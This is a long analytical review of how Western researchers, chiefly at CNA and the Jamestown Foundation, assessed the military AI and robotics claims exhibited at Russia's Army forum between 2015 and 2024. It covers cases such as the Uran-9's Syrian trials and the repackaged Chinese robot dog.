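# How Western analysts have read the military AI claims made at Russia's Army forum

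## The Army forum and the analysts who followed it

The International Military-Technical Forum "Army", or Army forum, was an arms show that Russia's Ministry of Defence held every year from 2015 to 2024 at Patriot Park, a military-themed park and exhibition centre in Kubinka, near Moscow. Companies and military institutes brought tanks, aircraft, radars and rifles, and increasingly robots, drones and software that they said used artificial intelligence. Much of Russia's work on military AI is secret, so Western researchers read the announcements from the show closely. They included Samuel Bendett and his colleagues at CNA, a research organisation in Virginia, and Roger McDermott of the Jamestown Foundation in Washington. The reliability of their readings depends on what an arms show can prove about an army, which depends partly on who ran the show and why.

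### Who ran the forum, and what for

The first forum ran from 16 to 19 June 2015. The ministry had never before organised an exhibition of that size, according to the Presidential Library's *Internet and society* (2015). The forum's aims grew over the next two years, according to CNA's *Artificial Intelligence in Russia* (2020), a newsletter issue devoted to Army-2020. In 2015 the ministry wanted to find advanced ideas for arms production and to make military service popular. It added the promotion of Russian weapons abroad in 2016, and support for young researchers and "the patriotic education of citizens" in 2017.

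Exports mattered from the first day. At the 2015 opening, Vladimir Putin told delegates from 59 countries that he hoped they would see how reliable and effective Russian weapons were (Interfax, *Demand for Russian weapons stable, orders formed for years ahead*, 2015). The forum promoted patriotism just as visibly. At Army-2023, a reporter for The Moscow Times (2023) watched children learn to assemble and take apart mock firearms. *Better Talk About Your Problems* (2015), a post on the English-language blog Russian Defense Policy, described the first forum as an event to raise Russians' pride in their forces, not to discuss their deficiencies.

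The exhibition filled the halls and open ground of Patriot Park. Nearby, tanks gave firing demonstrations at the Alabino range, amphibious vehicles crossed a lake, and aircraft were on display at the Kubinka air base. The Russian Ministry of Defence's brochure for Army-2020 sorted the exhibits into forty thematic sections, from drones and robots to sports equipment. No section was devoted to artificial intelligence, so anyone who wanted to count the AI at the forum had to look for radars, drones or command software whose makers said they used it.

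The forum ran a conference programme alongside the exhibition, and from 2018 this included a separate conference on AI. In 2019 the programme had 173 events and 11,699 participants, by the ministry's count. Bendett pointed out in June 2020 that the forum hosted classified as well as unclassified discussions, so outsiders could follow only part of it.

The ministry also used the forum to sign contracts. At Army-2020 it announced 41, worth 1.16 trillion rubles. A deputy defence minister said that officials had signed 17 of them in advance and only handed them over at the show (*Russian Mod Sings Contracts for over $13 Billion at ARMY-2020*, New Defence Order. Strategy, 2020). The signing was partly ceremonial, but the contracts were real commitments to buy.

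Arms buyers and sellers ran the Army forum together. Rosoboronexport, the state arms exporter, sponsored it, and its director sat on the organising committee under the defence minister, Sergei Shoigu (Rosoboronexport 2017). The exporter named the space agency and Rostec as co-organisers. Rostec, a state corporation that owns much of the arms industry, was also a major exhibitor, and one of its divisions won the forum's prize for the best information technology project at Army-2020. None of these bodies had much reason to publicly test an exhibit claim, meaning a maker's or official's statement about what a system can do.

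### The organisers' own numbers

Nearly every figure for the forum's size comes from its organisers. The press centre counted more than 500,000 visitors in 2016, according to TASS's *Army-2016 forum visited by over 500,000 people* (2016). Shoigu put the 2020 total at over 1.4 million, according to TASS's *Russia inks export contracts to the tune of over $380 mln* (2020); CNA reported "nearly 1.5 million". Satellite events took place that year in every military district and at the Northern Fleet, so the total may include people who never went to Kubinka.

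Counts of exhibits differ much more. Shoigu spoke of over 28,000 samples from more than 1,400 organisations at Army-2020, according to *92 Foreign Delegations Attended ARMY-2020* (New Defence Order. Strategy, 2020), while CNA wrote of over 5,000 weapons systems and technologies. The most likely explanation is that the ministry counted every item on every stand, including boots and spare parts. Forecasts were also unreliable. In March 2015 the ministry expected more than 1,000 organisations at the first forum, according to *Russia to present more than 5,000 samples of new armaments* (TASS, 2015). By June the number was "more than 500 companies" in *Army-2015 forum* (TASS, 2015). The numbering of the forums also varies. CNA called Army-2020 the fifth, but it was the sixth counting from 2015.

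The last forum was smaller. The official website of the International Military-Technical Forum ARMY lists 1,069 organisations and 21,322 samples over three days in August 2024. The organisers advertised another for 2025, but it did not take place.

### The analysts and their readers

CNA is a nonprofit organisation with more than 500 analysts. Its largest military component, the Center for Naval Analyses, is the US Navy's only federally funded research and development center, a type of institute that works for one government sponsor over the long term. Around 2020, CNA's Russia Studies Program began a year-long survey of Russian AI for the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, then the Pentagon's office for military AI. The team published more than twenty newsletters, roughly one every two weeks. The survey ended with *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in Russia*, a long report by eight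 authors (Edmonds, Bendett and colleagues, 2021). The work was intended for US policymakers but was public, and the Naval Postgraduate School's *AI and Autonomy in Russia* brought it to a wider military audience.

Bendett, the best known of the group on this subject, trained in law and diplomacy. He worked for the US Congress and the National Defense University before joining CNA, and he advises a Defense Department information centre on Russian military autonomy, according to *Samuel Bendett*, a biography from the Washington think tank CSIS. His strength is his knowledge of Russian institutions and the Russian press. The CNA team consulted colleagues in another department about the engineering and stated that its report was not a technical review.

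William Geimer founded the Jamestown Foundation in 1984 while working with Arkady Shevchenko, a senior Soviet diplomat who had defected, according to the foundation's *About Us* page. Individuals, companies and charitable foundations fund it, among them the Smith Richardson and Sarah Scaife foundations, and it says its readers include officials, academics, journalists and business leaders. McDermott wrote on the Russian military for one of its main publications, the *Eurasia Daily Monitor*, which carries short articles on current events. He also held a research post at King's College London and lectured at the German armed forces' staff college.

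CNA stressed Russia's weak technological base in its summary of the project, *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in Russia*, and said that the country "may not be a primary driver of AI innovation". Both bodies write for people whose job is to watch for threats from Russia, so a reader might suspect them of exaggerating, but CNA's overall finding does not fit that suspicion. The material the analysts had to work with was a bigger problem than any such bias.

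### How they worked

In a talk at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Bendett said that all of his material was public and came from Russian-language media (*Transcript from Russian Advances in Military Automation and AI*, 2020). Specialists call this kind of work open-source analysis. One entry from CNA's issue on Army-2020, about a system for controlling groups of robots with neural networks, shows the steps involved.

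The team first collected the Russian reports, in this case from the state news agency TASS, the ministry's television channel Zvezda and the newspaper *Vzglyad*. It identified the maker as Roselectronics, a Rostec subsidiary. It then recorded the claim that the system was supposed to make combat robots three times as effective by reducing the human role in command, using phrases such as "Rostec claims" to attribute it. The team also compared the claim with what the military had said before. CNA noted that the idea fitted lessons from the war in Syria and a long-standing wish for a single network of battlefield information. More generally, it related the exhibits to the "intellectualization of weapons", the official phrase for adding AI and automated decision support to weapons, which was a priority in the planned armament programme for 2024 to 2033.

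CNA ended with a mixed judgement. It wrote that the development was consistent with Russian military efforts, but that Russian experts worried about hacking and some Russian firms depended on Google software and foreign processors.

A claim that is "consistent with" official plans is good evidence of what the ministry wants but little evidence that the system works, since makers read the same plans and know what the ministry hopes to hear. CNA gave no baseline for the threefold improvement and no test result. Eight months later, Edmonds and colleagues repeated the figure, again attributing it to Rostec and citing no test result.

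CNA's source lists show how much of this material came from interested parties. Its Army-2020 issue lists fifteen items under the seven systems. Eight are from state media: TASS four times, and RIA Novosti, Radio Sputnik, Zvezda and the government newspaper *Rossiyskaya Gazeta* once each. Three more are from the makers or their parent corporation. The other four are from an aviation news site, a technology site, a weapons enthusiast's site and *Vzglyad*. The account of the AI conference relies on a single article in *Krasnaya Zvezda*, the ministry's own newspaper. When several state outlets carry the same company statement, the analyst still has only one source. But the Russian press was of some use as a check, because the awkward fact about Google software came from *Vzglyad*.

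CNA sometimes challenged the claims itself. It said that Russian developers tend to exaggerate their products' characteristics. It was openly sceptical of a company that promised to predict pandemics and political events from media reports, because false news could fool such a system and the company had not explained how it would filter its sources.

McDermott worked from similar material but had less opportunity to sift it. His preview of Army-2019, the Jamestown Foundation's *Moscow Pursues Artificial Intelligence for Military Application* (2019), relied largely on Russian press reports from a single day in May. He warned that few specifications were public. The reports conflicted even on the purpose of one exhibit, a vehicle called Mars. Some described a robotic truck for carrying cargo and wounded soldiers, while another described a rocket system. McDermott recorded both versions but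 could not determine which was correct.

Neither CNA's issue on Army-2020 nor McDermott's preview mentions a visit to the forum, and both seem to have been written from a distance. CNA took its photographs from Russian websites and noted that the full programme of the AI conference was unavailable. McDermott did know Russia at first hand. In his 2022 book, *Russia's Path to the High-Tech Battlespace*, he recalls a 2011 military conference in Moscow and thanks Russian colleagues for discussions that lasted until the invasion of Ukraine. Such contacts can help an analyst judge a claim, but they don't replace inspecting the exhibits.

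### From a model to a weapon in use

Arms shows may display a mock-up next to a weapon that has been in service for years. The table lists the usual stages between the two and the evidence an outsider would want for each.

| Stage | What exists | Evidence an outsider would want |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A mock-up or a design on a screen | The object itself |
| Prototype | A working example | A demonstration or film of it working |
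| Trials | Tests by the maker or the military | Dates, conditions and results |
| Contract | An order from the ministry | The system's name, quantity and delivery date |
| Serial production | Repeated manufacture of one design | Factory output and deliveries |
| Fielded system | Weapons in regular use by units | Named units, trained crews, exercises |
| Proven in combat | Repeated use against an enemy | Results confirmed by more than the maker's side |

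Some machines that look like weapons on their way to the army are never meant for full production. Edmonds and colleagues described the Marker, a ground robot, as a test bed for other technologies, and noted that the developers of an uncrewed version of the T-14 tank did not plan to mass-produce it. By contrast, for Bylina, an electronic warfare system, the same report lists formal tests in 2017, first deliveries in 2018 and a goal of equipping every electronic warfare brigade by 2025. This record is much stronger, though it also comes from Russian reporting, and it is better evidence for the system's delivery than for the claims about its AI.

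Russia sent several drones and ground robots to Syria while they were still in trials, and Bendett told his audience that not all of those tests succeeded. An exhibitor's sign that reads "Tested in Syria" therefore means only that the system underwent trials in harsher conditions than a firing range, and it may not have passed them.

### What "AI" could mean on a stand

The term "AI" covered at least four different things. The simplest was remote control, which is not AI, although a crowd watching an operator drive a vehicle this way sees a robot. Image recognition is software that picks out objects, such as tanks, in a camera picture. Decision support sorts information and recommends an action to a person. Autonomy means the machine carries out a task without an operator directing it at the time. How hard that is depends greatly on the task, since steering around a ditch is far easier than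 choosing whom to shoot.

It seemed to Bendett in 2020 that the ministry mostly meant decision support when it talked about AI. Its official position was that a human had to stay in the loop and approve the decision to fire. But officials also spoke of future weapons that would find and attack targets on their own, and manufacturers switched readily between these ideas. Edmonds and colleagues found Russian firms converting existing armoured vehicles to autonomous, semi-autonomous or merely remote-controlled operation, though the three versions could look the same from the outside.

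The CNA team warned that many people who wrote or spoke about AI did not necessarily understand it, and that reports often credited a system with "AI components" but gave little or no further detail. It included such systems in its table anyway because it wanted to map everything the Russians associated with AI. That was reasonable for a map, but it makes the table's length a poor measure of how much AI the Russian military had. One entry was a landmine said to tell soldiers from civilians by their footsteps. The team commented that mines had long used signatures of this sort, so AI's role was unclear.

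An exhibit by itself can establish the two earliest stages. An object on a stand shows that at least a model exists, and a machine that drives or fires at Alabino shows a working prototype, though on a course the organisers chose and without enemy radio jamming. A signing ceremony can establish a contract if the ministry names the system and the quantity. Any stage after that needs evidence from factories, units or the battlefield.

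An exhibit is even weaker evidence of what a claim of "AI" means. A demonstration of software labelling tanks on a screen shows only that the software can label those tanks in those pictures. A moving vehicle with nobody inside shows even less, because its operator may be in a tent a hundred metres away. The surest way to find out would be to cut the radio link and see what the vehicle does, but visitors to an arms show can't do that.

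## Readings before the full-scale war, 2015 to 2021

### From robots to AI conferences

In its issue on Army-2020, CNA reviewed the earlier forums and described a steady turn towards AI. The first programmes dealt mostly with robotics, drones and information security, and in 2015 armoured robots and drone flights drew the crowds. In 2016 one roundtable discussed the "intellectualization" of electronic warfare (jamming and intercepting enemy signals). The 2017 forum had sessions on a "digital army" and on supercomputers, and the Ministry of Economic Development led one on AI. CNA describes a two-day AI conference in 2018 on subjects from data mining to decision support, which the defence and education ministries organised with the Academy of Sciences and the Russian Association of Artificial Intelligence. The 2019 conference aimed, more practically, to get AI into automated military products,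 and one of its roundtables discussed the obstacles.

CNA's claim that AI took up a growing share of the forum's programme is plausible, but its evidence is thin. It picked out "key" roundtables for each year and gave no totals, so nobody can check the claim. The first forum already had a roundtable on AI and decision support. The 2018 conference may not have been part of the forum, since the programme CNA cites is dated 14 March and the forum took place in August.

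By 2020 the programme listed more than 70 roundtables. About a dozen dealt with information technology, and a handful had AI in the title, including some organised by the navy, the Strategic Rocket Forces and the military medical service. CNA took the titles to mean that AI development was spread across the whole military. They are better evidence of widespread interest, because a roundtable doesn't require a working system. Major General Andrei Goncharov, who ran the ministry's directorate for advanced research, made a more revealing remark at that year's AI conference. He said that his ministry and the education ministry were looking into how to give AI developers access to data. Most modern AI learns from large amounts of data, so a military still discussing access in August 2020 had basic work ahead of it.

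When Army-2018 opened, *Russia Is Giving the World a Preview of Some of Its Most Advanced Military Equipment* (Bendett, 2018) showed that the exhibits lagged behind the claims. The arms maker Kalashnikov presented Igoryok, a walking machine with two gripping arms, and promised a working model for the following year. Igoryok had a cabin for an operator, so it was not uncrewed. Another company, Burevestnik, announced an armoured uncrewed ground vehicle that it had not yet built.

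Kalashnikov also showed a neural network meant to pick out targets and pass their coordinates to gun modules, assault boats and a ground robot called Soratnik. Bendett recalled that the company had tried to present neural-network guns a year earlier, and that nothing more had come out about them since. Comparing a claim with the previous year's is one of the easiest checks an analyst can make, and it requires no access to the exhibit. Bendett thought much could be learned about how Russia imagined future war from the number of heavy combat robots, but that Moscow had "a long way to go" before they were ready for combat.

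### The Uran-9 in Syria

Reported failures of the Uran-9 in Syria gave Bendett another reason for caution that summer. The Uran-9 is a remote-controlled ground vehicle the size of a small tank, armed with a 30 mm cannon, a machine gun and anti-tank missiles. Army Recognition's *Strong failures of Russian Uran-9 unmanned ground vehicle in Syria* (2018) includes a photograph of it at Army-2016.

Around the Victory Day parade of May 2018, Yury Borisov, then a deputy defence minister, said that the Uran-9 had proved itself in Syria. Hollings wrote in *Russia claims its unmanned drone-tank has seen combat in Syria* that few outsiders believed him. Bendett told Hollings that he would have expected heavy coverage of such tests, because the Russian media were proud of the vehicle, but that the tests might have been held in secret. Western reporting could also overstate the vehicle's abilities. Hollings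 doubted its combat record but wrongly called it "autonomous".

One of the ministry's researchers had apparently contradicted Borisov weeks earlier. In early April 2018, A. P. Anisimov of the ministry's 3rd Central Research Institute presented the results of the Syrian trials at a conference at the naval academy in St Petersburg, according to Defence Blog's *Syrian combat trials expose flaws in Russia's unmanned mini-tank*. Among low buildings, operators could control the vehicle from only 300 to 500 metres away, though it was designed to work at up to three kilometres. They lost control of it 17 times for up to a minute and twice for up to an hour and a half. The cannon had six firing delays and one complete failure. Because its weapons and sights were not stabilised, the vehicle had to stop to shoot.

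Anisimov concluded that such robots would not be able to fight effectively in ordinary combat for another 10 to 15 years. He suggested using them for one-off attacks on fortified positions.

Bendett (2018), in *Russian Ground Battlefield Robots*, thought that some faults were normal in a first combat trial but that so many at once pointed to wider problems with Russian ground robots. He also re-examined a test video that the ministry had released, in which the Uran-9 drove on a large open range with a few obstacles and fired its machine guns on the move but its cannon only when standing still. The video was already public, but observers had assumed that the vehicle would perform as advertised.

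Bendett reasonably added "if true" to his reading, since every detailed account of the failures goes back to one source, Anisimov's paper. The paper is still a good source, because a ministry researcher had little to gain by inventing faults in a weapon that the ministry had been advertising for two years.

The army adopted the Uran-9 in 2019, but this does not seem to have meant that it was a fielded system. The army adopted it despite "serious deficiencies", according to Allik, Fahey and colleagues (2021) in *The Rise of Russia's Military Robots*, a study for the Estonian think tank ICDS. Official trials were still going on in December 2020, as The National Interest's *Could Russia's Military Soon Have "Terminator" Robots?* (2020) reported. In 2021 the ministry announced a unit of 20 vehicles to study how to use them, according to Bendett, Boulègue and colleagues (2021) in *Advanced military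 technology in Russia*, a report for the London think tank Chatham House.

### McDermott's preview of Army-2019

McDermott's article for the Jamestown Foundation, published in June 2019 shortly before that year's forum, names three planned exhibits: Khameleon, a rifle system that used AI to give its user elements of virtual reality; Kudesnik, a simulator for the Airborne Forces; and Mars, the disputed truck or rocket system. The simulator was training equipment, and the rifle system probably was too.

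McDermott drew a broad conclusion from this and some other material, writing that the advances in robotics and AI "stem from a determined state-level planning process". One paragraph earlier he had said more cautiously that they "appear to include" a long-term plan. He then conceded that it was unclear how much the ministry was investing in robots, which is important for assessing such a plan.

His other evidence came from outside the forum. The most warlike machine in the article, the Marker, appeared in a video that the state's Advanced Research Foundation had released in February. He also cited a 2013 issue of a military theory journal and a statement by Shoigu about hypersonic and laser weapons that did not concern AI.

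Later evidence supports about half of the inference. Mars turned out to be the truck, which Allik, McDermott and colleagues list as an unarmed vehicle that can carry six men or about 500 kilograms of supplies. The state was certainly pushing robotics. Bendett had noted in 2018 that the ministry had set up a research and testing centre for robots and held a yearly conference on them. Shoigu personally led a commission on the subject.

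But Defense One's *Russia's Military Is Writing an Armed-Robot Playbook* (2019) reported in November that the ministry was asking arms companies for ideas on how to use robots in urban and coastal combat. RIA Novosti attributed the request to "the virtual absence of a unified concept" for using them. The national AI strategy Putin signed in October 2019 set no military priorities either. Russia had institutions, prototypes and interest from its leaders, but five months after McDermott's article its forces still had no agreed idea of what the robots were for. McDermott could not have learned this from the planned exhibits, and his case for a state programme would have been about as strong without them.

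### Army-2020: a radar and six other systems

CNA's issue on Army-2020 covers seven systems, and its entry on the Resonance-N early-warning radar best shows what an analyst could learn from an exhibition stand. Visitors saw a model of the radar, which in reality consists of several large structures on about 2.5 acres and scans in all directions for aircraft and missiles that are hard to detect. Its claimed range is 600 kilometres against aircraft and 1,100 against ballistic missiles. According to CNA, it was already in service in the Russian Arctic, and Russia had sold it to Iran and Egypt.

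Alexander Shcherbinko, deputy head of the company that makes the radar, described a newer feature, which he called the cognitive function. He said the radar's computers analysed their own detections, found and corrected errors, and learned from experience to develop better detection algorithms. The developer also claimed that the radar could potentially track Israel's F-35s, American-made aircraft whose shape and materials make them hard for radar to detect.

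As with the Bylina electronic warfare system, the radar's service record is evidence that it was delivered, but not evidence of its AI, and CNA did not say which version the Arctic units had. It is also unclear whether the function was AI in any strong sense, since radars have long adjusted automatically to background noise. To test the claim, an outsider would need detection results for the same kinds of target from before and after the supposed learning. For the F-35, they would need to know how far away the radar detected the aircraft and how long it could track it. CNA had none of this information. The choice of an Israeli aircraft also reads like a sales pitch, since Iran was a customer.

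In this entry, CNA warned about exaggeration by Russian developers but did not dismiss the claim. It inferred that the ministry had long worried about American aerospace technology and wanted AI to help its early-warning radars process data faster and support better decisions. This is a reasonable conclusion about the ministry's priorities, but it rests mostly on what CNA already knew. The only new evidence from the stand was that a radar company now thought machine learning would help sell its product.

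The other entries were mostly further from use. The table gives the state of each system as CNA described it.

| System | What its maker or an official said | State in August 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Resonance-N radar | Learns from experience and could track the F-35 | In service and exported |
| Avtomatika's counter-drone systems | Identify drones by themselves; one makes a field that no drone can cross | Portable equipment on show |
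| Sphere satellite programme | Will need AI to manage its satellites | A plan running to 2030 |
| Roselectronics robot control | Neural networks make combat robots three times as effective | On display |
| Okhotnik combat drone | Will find and attack targets by itself | Prototype, apparently not on show |
| RTI videoconferencing | Uses AI to analyse public data, on Russian chips | On offer |
| RTI prediction system | Will detect coming pandemics and political events | In development |

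Roselectronics, the Rostec company behind the "threefold" figure, said its system gathered target information from satellites, drones and radar and passed it to the robots. CNA did not report whether the figure measured speed, targets hit or the number of operators. At the same forum, the head of the engineering troops said scientists were still working on a neural network to control mine-clearing robots, a simpler job than fighting.

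CNA was harder on the technology company RTI and its prediction system than on Rostec, probably more because of what its analysts could judge for themselves than because of the merits of the two claims. Analysts who read the Russian press for a living know how much false news it contains, but they would need engineering data to check a neural network.

The ministry had already recognised that foreign technology, such as the Google software and processors that some Russian firms relied on, could contain backdoors for spies and be cut off by sanctions. It had therefore told buyers to prefer domestic products, and RTI built its videoconferencing system on Russian Elbrus chips to meet that preference. A robot that works on an exhibition stand with an imported processor may still be impossible to mass-produce if imports stop.

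Okhotnik, a heavy combat drone, is the oddest entry. CNA listed it under "Systems Exhibited at Army-2020" while noting that the ministry did not appear to have shown it. TASS had reported from the forum that the drone would get AI and operate "fully autonomously", and the ministry said deliveries would start in 2024. CNA was recording an announcement that coincided with the forum, which provided no physical evidence to support it.

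### The assessments of 2021

Three general assessments appeared the next year, from ICDS in February, CNA in May and Chatham House in September. They were not fully independent of each other. Bendett co-wrote the CNA report and wrote the robotics chapter for Chatham House. That chapter's lists of drones, ground robots and underwater vehicles came from CNA. McDermott co-wrote the ICDS study, which quotes Bendett.

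CNA's report depended on forum material mainly through CNA's newsletters, which Edmonds and colleagues used to map the field and find subjects for deeper research. The military section relied more on Russian news reports than the government section did, since the latter could draw on official documents.

The ICDS study bases its argument largely on Russian military journals and covers the forum mostly in an annex on ground robots. The annex acknowledges that its specifications for the Paladin, a combat vehicle Rostec unveiled at Army-2019, are estimates based on the armoured vehicle underneath, because Rostec said so little about it. It also records systems that disappeared from view, such as Strelok, a small armed robot that appeared at a Russian arms exhibition in 2013 and never again. The main text is less carefully sourced in one place, where it cites a May 2019 news item about a parachute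 trainer due at Army-2019 to support the claim that many prototypes had been through trials in Syria. The item is apparently one of those McDermott had used for his preview.

Chatham House used the forum less often. Its source for the plan to give Okhotnik onboard AI is the same TASS story from Army-2020 that CNA had used. It also describes the Grom, a drone meant to fly alongside crewed fighters, citing a blog post about that year's exhibits. The text presents Grom as a concept, but the report also includes it, with its range still "to be determined", in a list of drones "deployed by the Russian armed forces". This is probably a slip, but anyone who consulted only the list would think Grom was already in service.

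The reports gave similar accounts of what Russia could do at the time. Margarita Konaev of Georgetown University, who wrote the AI chapter for Bendett and colleagues, said that all Russian drones and ground robots were remotely operated "outside of experimental prototypes". Allik and colleagues thought it unlikely that Russia could deploy autonomous ground vehicles in the near future. Edmonds and colleagues found that Russia was short of experts and lagged behind the larger players in AI, though it was making some improvement.

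Analysts differed more on where this was leading. ICDS called Russian research on military robots "relatively well advanced" and described an explicitly hypothetical attack on Estonia in which uncrewed vehicles led the way and the defenders had almost no safe places left. ICDS also conceded that many robots from exhibitions "will never become actual capabilities" and that no public information existed on the scale of the research. A small country on Russia's border has good reason to plan for bad cases, but the scenario is not evidence of capability. Konaev's view was in between. She pointed out that American researchers had published 58 times as many machine-learning papers as Russian researchers between 2010 and 2018, but she still thought it unwise to discount Russia.

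Analysts also disagreed about whether Russia had developed a drone that could strike targets. ICDS wrote in February 2021 that Russian industry had yet to do so, while Bendett reported that the military had acquired one, the Orion, in late 2020.

The best-supported capability in the reports was using small reconnaissance drones to find targets for artillery. Russia had practised this in Ukraine and Syria, and its brigades had their own drone companies. These drones were remote-controlled, and the evidence for them came from battlefields and the organisation of units. The main gap became clear in 2020, when Azerbaijan defeated Armenian forces in Nagorno-Karabakh, relying heavily on armed drones and on loitering munitions, which circle until they have a target and are destroyed when they strike it. Bendett wrote that Russia had neither in active service during that war. Afterwards, the ministry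 asked its arms industry to speed up work on both.

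## The wartime forums of 2022 to 2024 and the cancellation of 2025

### Army-2022: orders and a new AI department

Army-2022 opened on 15 August 2022, almost six months after Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Bendett and Edmonds (2022) reviewed it for CNA a month later in *ARMY-2022 Recap*. They covered the defence ministry's purchases and the reorganisation of its AI work before describing any of the robots on display. The contracts came to over 520 billion rubles, or more than $8 billion. They included orders for more Orlan-10, Orlan-30, Eleron-3 and Orion drones, all of which Russia was already using in Ukraine.

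Bendett and Edmonds also wrote in the recap that the forum had fewer cutting-edge platforms than before and more modernised versions of weapons in demand. They attributed this to several unnamed military analysts based in Russia and gave no count. The remark may have been a compliment, since in wartime a show of useful weapons looks better than one of prototypes.

The drone orders were stronger evidence than the exhibits. They showed what the ministry would pay for after six months of fighting, and outsiders could watch for more of these drones over Ukraine. But the recap gives no quantities or delivery dates, and it does not describe any of the four drones as using AI. The signing was also partly ceremonial, as it had been at Army-2020. Shoigu had announced 36 contracts worth 522 billion rubles about two weeks before the opening, according to DefenseMirror's *About 50 Foreign Delegations,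 1500 Enterprises to Participate in Russia's Army 2022* (2022).

The recap lists the new AI department first among its main developments. Alexander Osadchuk, the ministry's head of innovation, announced it at the forum, according to TASS's *Russia uses Ukraine combat experience to improve weapon systems*. The ministry said it needed to consolidate AI research across its own departments, research institutes and arms companies.

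Analysts had good reason to take the announcement of the department seriously. A prototype can disappear before the next forum, as Kalashnikov's neural-network guns apparently did, but a department has a named head who gives interviews and announces policies that analysts can follow for years. The announcement also implied that the ministry had not been coordinating its AI projects well. Bendett and Edmonds wrote cautiously that the department "may be central" to policy and that existing projects would "likely" report to it.

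Its head, Vasily Yelistratov, told Russian media that the war of the future would be a "war of machines", but he described the present as a transition and said that training people was still essential. At the same forum, Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Chernyshenko announced a separate national AI centre for business, science and government, to open that September. The idea for this centre dated from 2018.

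The recap then covers about fifteen uncrewed machines. Two small quadcopters were supposed to replace the Chinese DJI Mavic drones that Russian troops were using, and another drone looked like the American Switchblade loitering munition. Only the entry on Ural's robotic truck mentions image-recognition software. Kronstadt said it was just starting work on the final design of its Grom drone, which Chatham House had listed a year earlier as deployed.

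Bendett and Edmonds openly challenged only one exhibit, the "Fox" quadcopter, which was meant to harass Ukrainian soldiers at night by dropping munitions near them to cause stress. They commented that this seemed odd, because if the Russians knew where the soldiers were, it would be more useful to bomb them. The objection is sensible, although the Fox could wear down troops whose position was only roughly known. Like CNA's criticism of RTI's prediction system in 2020, the objection needed no engineering knowledge.

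The other machines got little more than a photograph and a description. Eleven of the recap's fourteen links for them lead to state media, including seven to TASS. The paragraphs on the contracts and the AI department have no links.

### The robot dog

The recap does not mention the M-81, an armed "robot dog" seen in a video that went viral on the forum's first day. The state news agency RIA Novosti showed it walking, lying down and turning around in a black cloth cover, with an RPG-26 anti-tank rocket launcher on its back. Its developer, the little-known company Machine Intellect, said it could carry and fire weapons, mark targets and stand guard. In civilian use, it was supposed to cross rubble and deliver medicine.

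Two outlets recognised the robot dog as the Go1, a companion robot that the Chinese company Unitree sold online from about $2,700. The War Zone's *Russia's Rocket-Toting Robot Dog Is Chinese, For Sale On Alibaba* (2022), published the same day, based the identification on the shape and position of the robot's "eyes", its silver colour and its proportions. *Chinese home bot passed off as combat robodog*, from the Russian investigative outlet The Insider, cited the octagonal head and the front cameras, which were visible through the cover. The Insider also looked up the developer in the Russian company register and found that the firm was four months old and that its address was an ordinary apartment building in St Petersburg.

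Neither outlet examined the robot under its cover, so the identification depends on how it looked, though the resemblance was very specific. The Moscow Times' *Russian RPG-Armed Robot Dog Revealed to Be Chinese Home Bot* (2022) reported a day after the unveiling that the developers had not commented. Queiroz's *Engineers reveal Russian robot dog capable of launching rockets* (2022), an article on a Brazilian technology site, reported that Machine Intellect later admitted using the Chinese robot for the presentation and promised a version made entirely in Russia. The article is a weak source, but the top speed it gives for the future Russian model, 17 km/h, is exactly what Unitree advertised for the Go1.

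Some of the criticism went too far. The Insider doubted that the Go1 could carry a loaded launcher, because it put the weapon's weight at 4.7 kilograms and the robot's limit at three. The Moscow Times gave the loaded weight as no more than three kilograms, which would be just within the limit. The doubts about whether the robot could fire the weapon are more convincing. RIA Novosti's video shows it carrying a launcher but does not show it firing. The War Zone could not tell whether the robot could aim or withstand the launch, although the RPG-26 has a fairly mild recoil. The Insider reported that American bloggers had mounted guns on the same model and found that the recoil could knock it over.

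The identification undermined Machine Intellect's claim to have developed the M-81, though not necessarily the robot's usefulness in war. Janes later reported that Ukrainian infantry near Bakhmut were trying out a four-legged robot for reconnaissance that closely resembled another Unitree model. The identification also showed how little checking an exhibit claim might go through, since the company got a consumer robot under a cover into the ministry's own show and a state news agency repeated its description. The War Zone spotted the problem using only photographs and an online shop. It is therefore a pity that CNA's recap left this out, especially as Bendett and Edmonds called import replacement a key topic of the forum.

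### Army-2023

Before Army-2023, Shoigu said the defence ministry planned to sign contracts worth more than 433 billion rubles, according to DefenseMirror's *Russian MoD to Sign Contracts Worth $4.7B at Army 2023 Show* (2023). On the forum's third day, the Russian Ministry of Defence (2023) reported signing more than 400 billion rubles' worth. This was well under half of the Army-2020 total, although the army was now fighting a major war. The ministry was probably placing most of its wartime orders elsewhere, so the forum's totals are a poor guide to what Russia was buying overall.

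Some exhibits were crude. The Moscow Times' *Russia Showcases New Weaponry, Captured Western Arms at Flagship Military Forum* (2023) describes a rudimentary drone carrying a bomb painted with the words "to Berlin" and "to London", next to a sign that read "Cheap delivery to Europe". The slogans were meant for visitors, but Soliton, the company that showed the drone, supplied drones and other equipment to the Russian military. Its simple drone may have been closer to the equipment used in the war than a sophisticated prototype would have been.

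Foreign governments were another audience. In an assessment reposted by The Odessa Journal as *ISW* (2023), the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington think tank, thought the Kremlin was using the forum to build military ties and to present itself as a reliable and technologically advanced partner. On this reading, a claim about an exhibit's AI could help Russia even if its own army never received the system.

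The following May, Bendett was still unsure how much military AI Russia was using. He wrote in CNAS's *The Role of AI in Russia's Confrontation with the West* (2024) that it was often difficult to estimate whether the ministry had used AI-enabled weapons, including in Ukraine.

### Army-2024: Belousov and Yelistratov

Andrei Belousov, who had replaced Shoigu as defence minister in May 2024, opened Army-2024 on 12 August. The Moscow Times (2024) reported that he said an army needed four things at once to succeed in modern war: advanced weapons, trained personnel, an effective system of management, and new tactics using drones and robots. He included AI under management, which fits Bendett's earlier impression that the ministry mostly used the term to mean decision support. Belousov was describing what Russia needed, so his speech is evidence only of priorities. A year earlier, Shoigu had used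 the forum to proclaim Russia's superiority over Ukraine and its Western allies.

Two days later, Yelistratov went much further, saying that the robots on all the stands "without any exception" had been tested and used in the war, and that developers had improved them after criticism from soldiers, according to TASS's *Robots on display at Army 2024 arms show adapted to real warfare* (2024). The ministry published the same claim in English.

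Yelistratov gave no list of systems, units or results. Even if he was right, the Uran-9's trials in Syria had shown how little such testing might prove. The claim is also hard to believe as worded, because the exhibits included an Iranian drone called Bavar, and Grom was on show again two years after Kronstadt said it was starting the final design. He may have meant only the smaller Russian machines, since he singled out a section for the domestic defence industry, but in that case "without any exception" was wrong.

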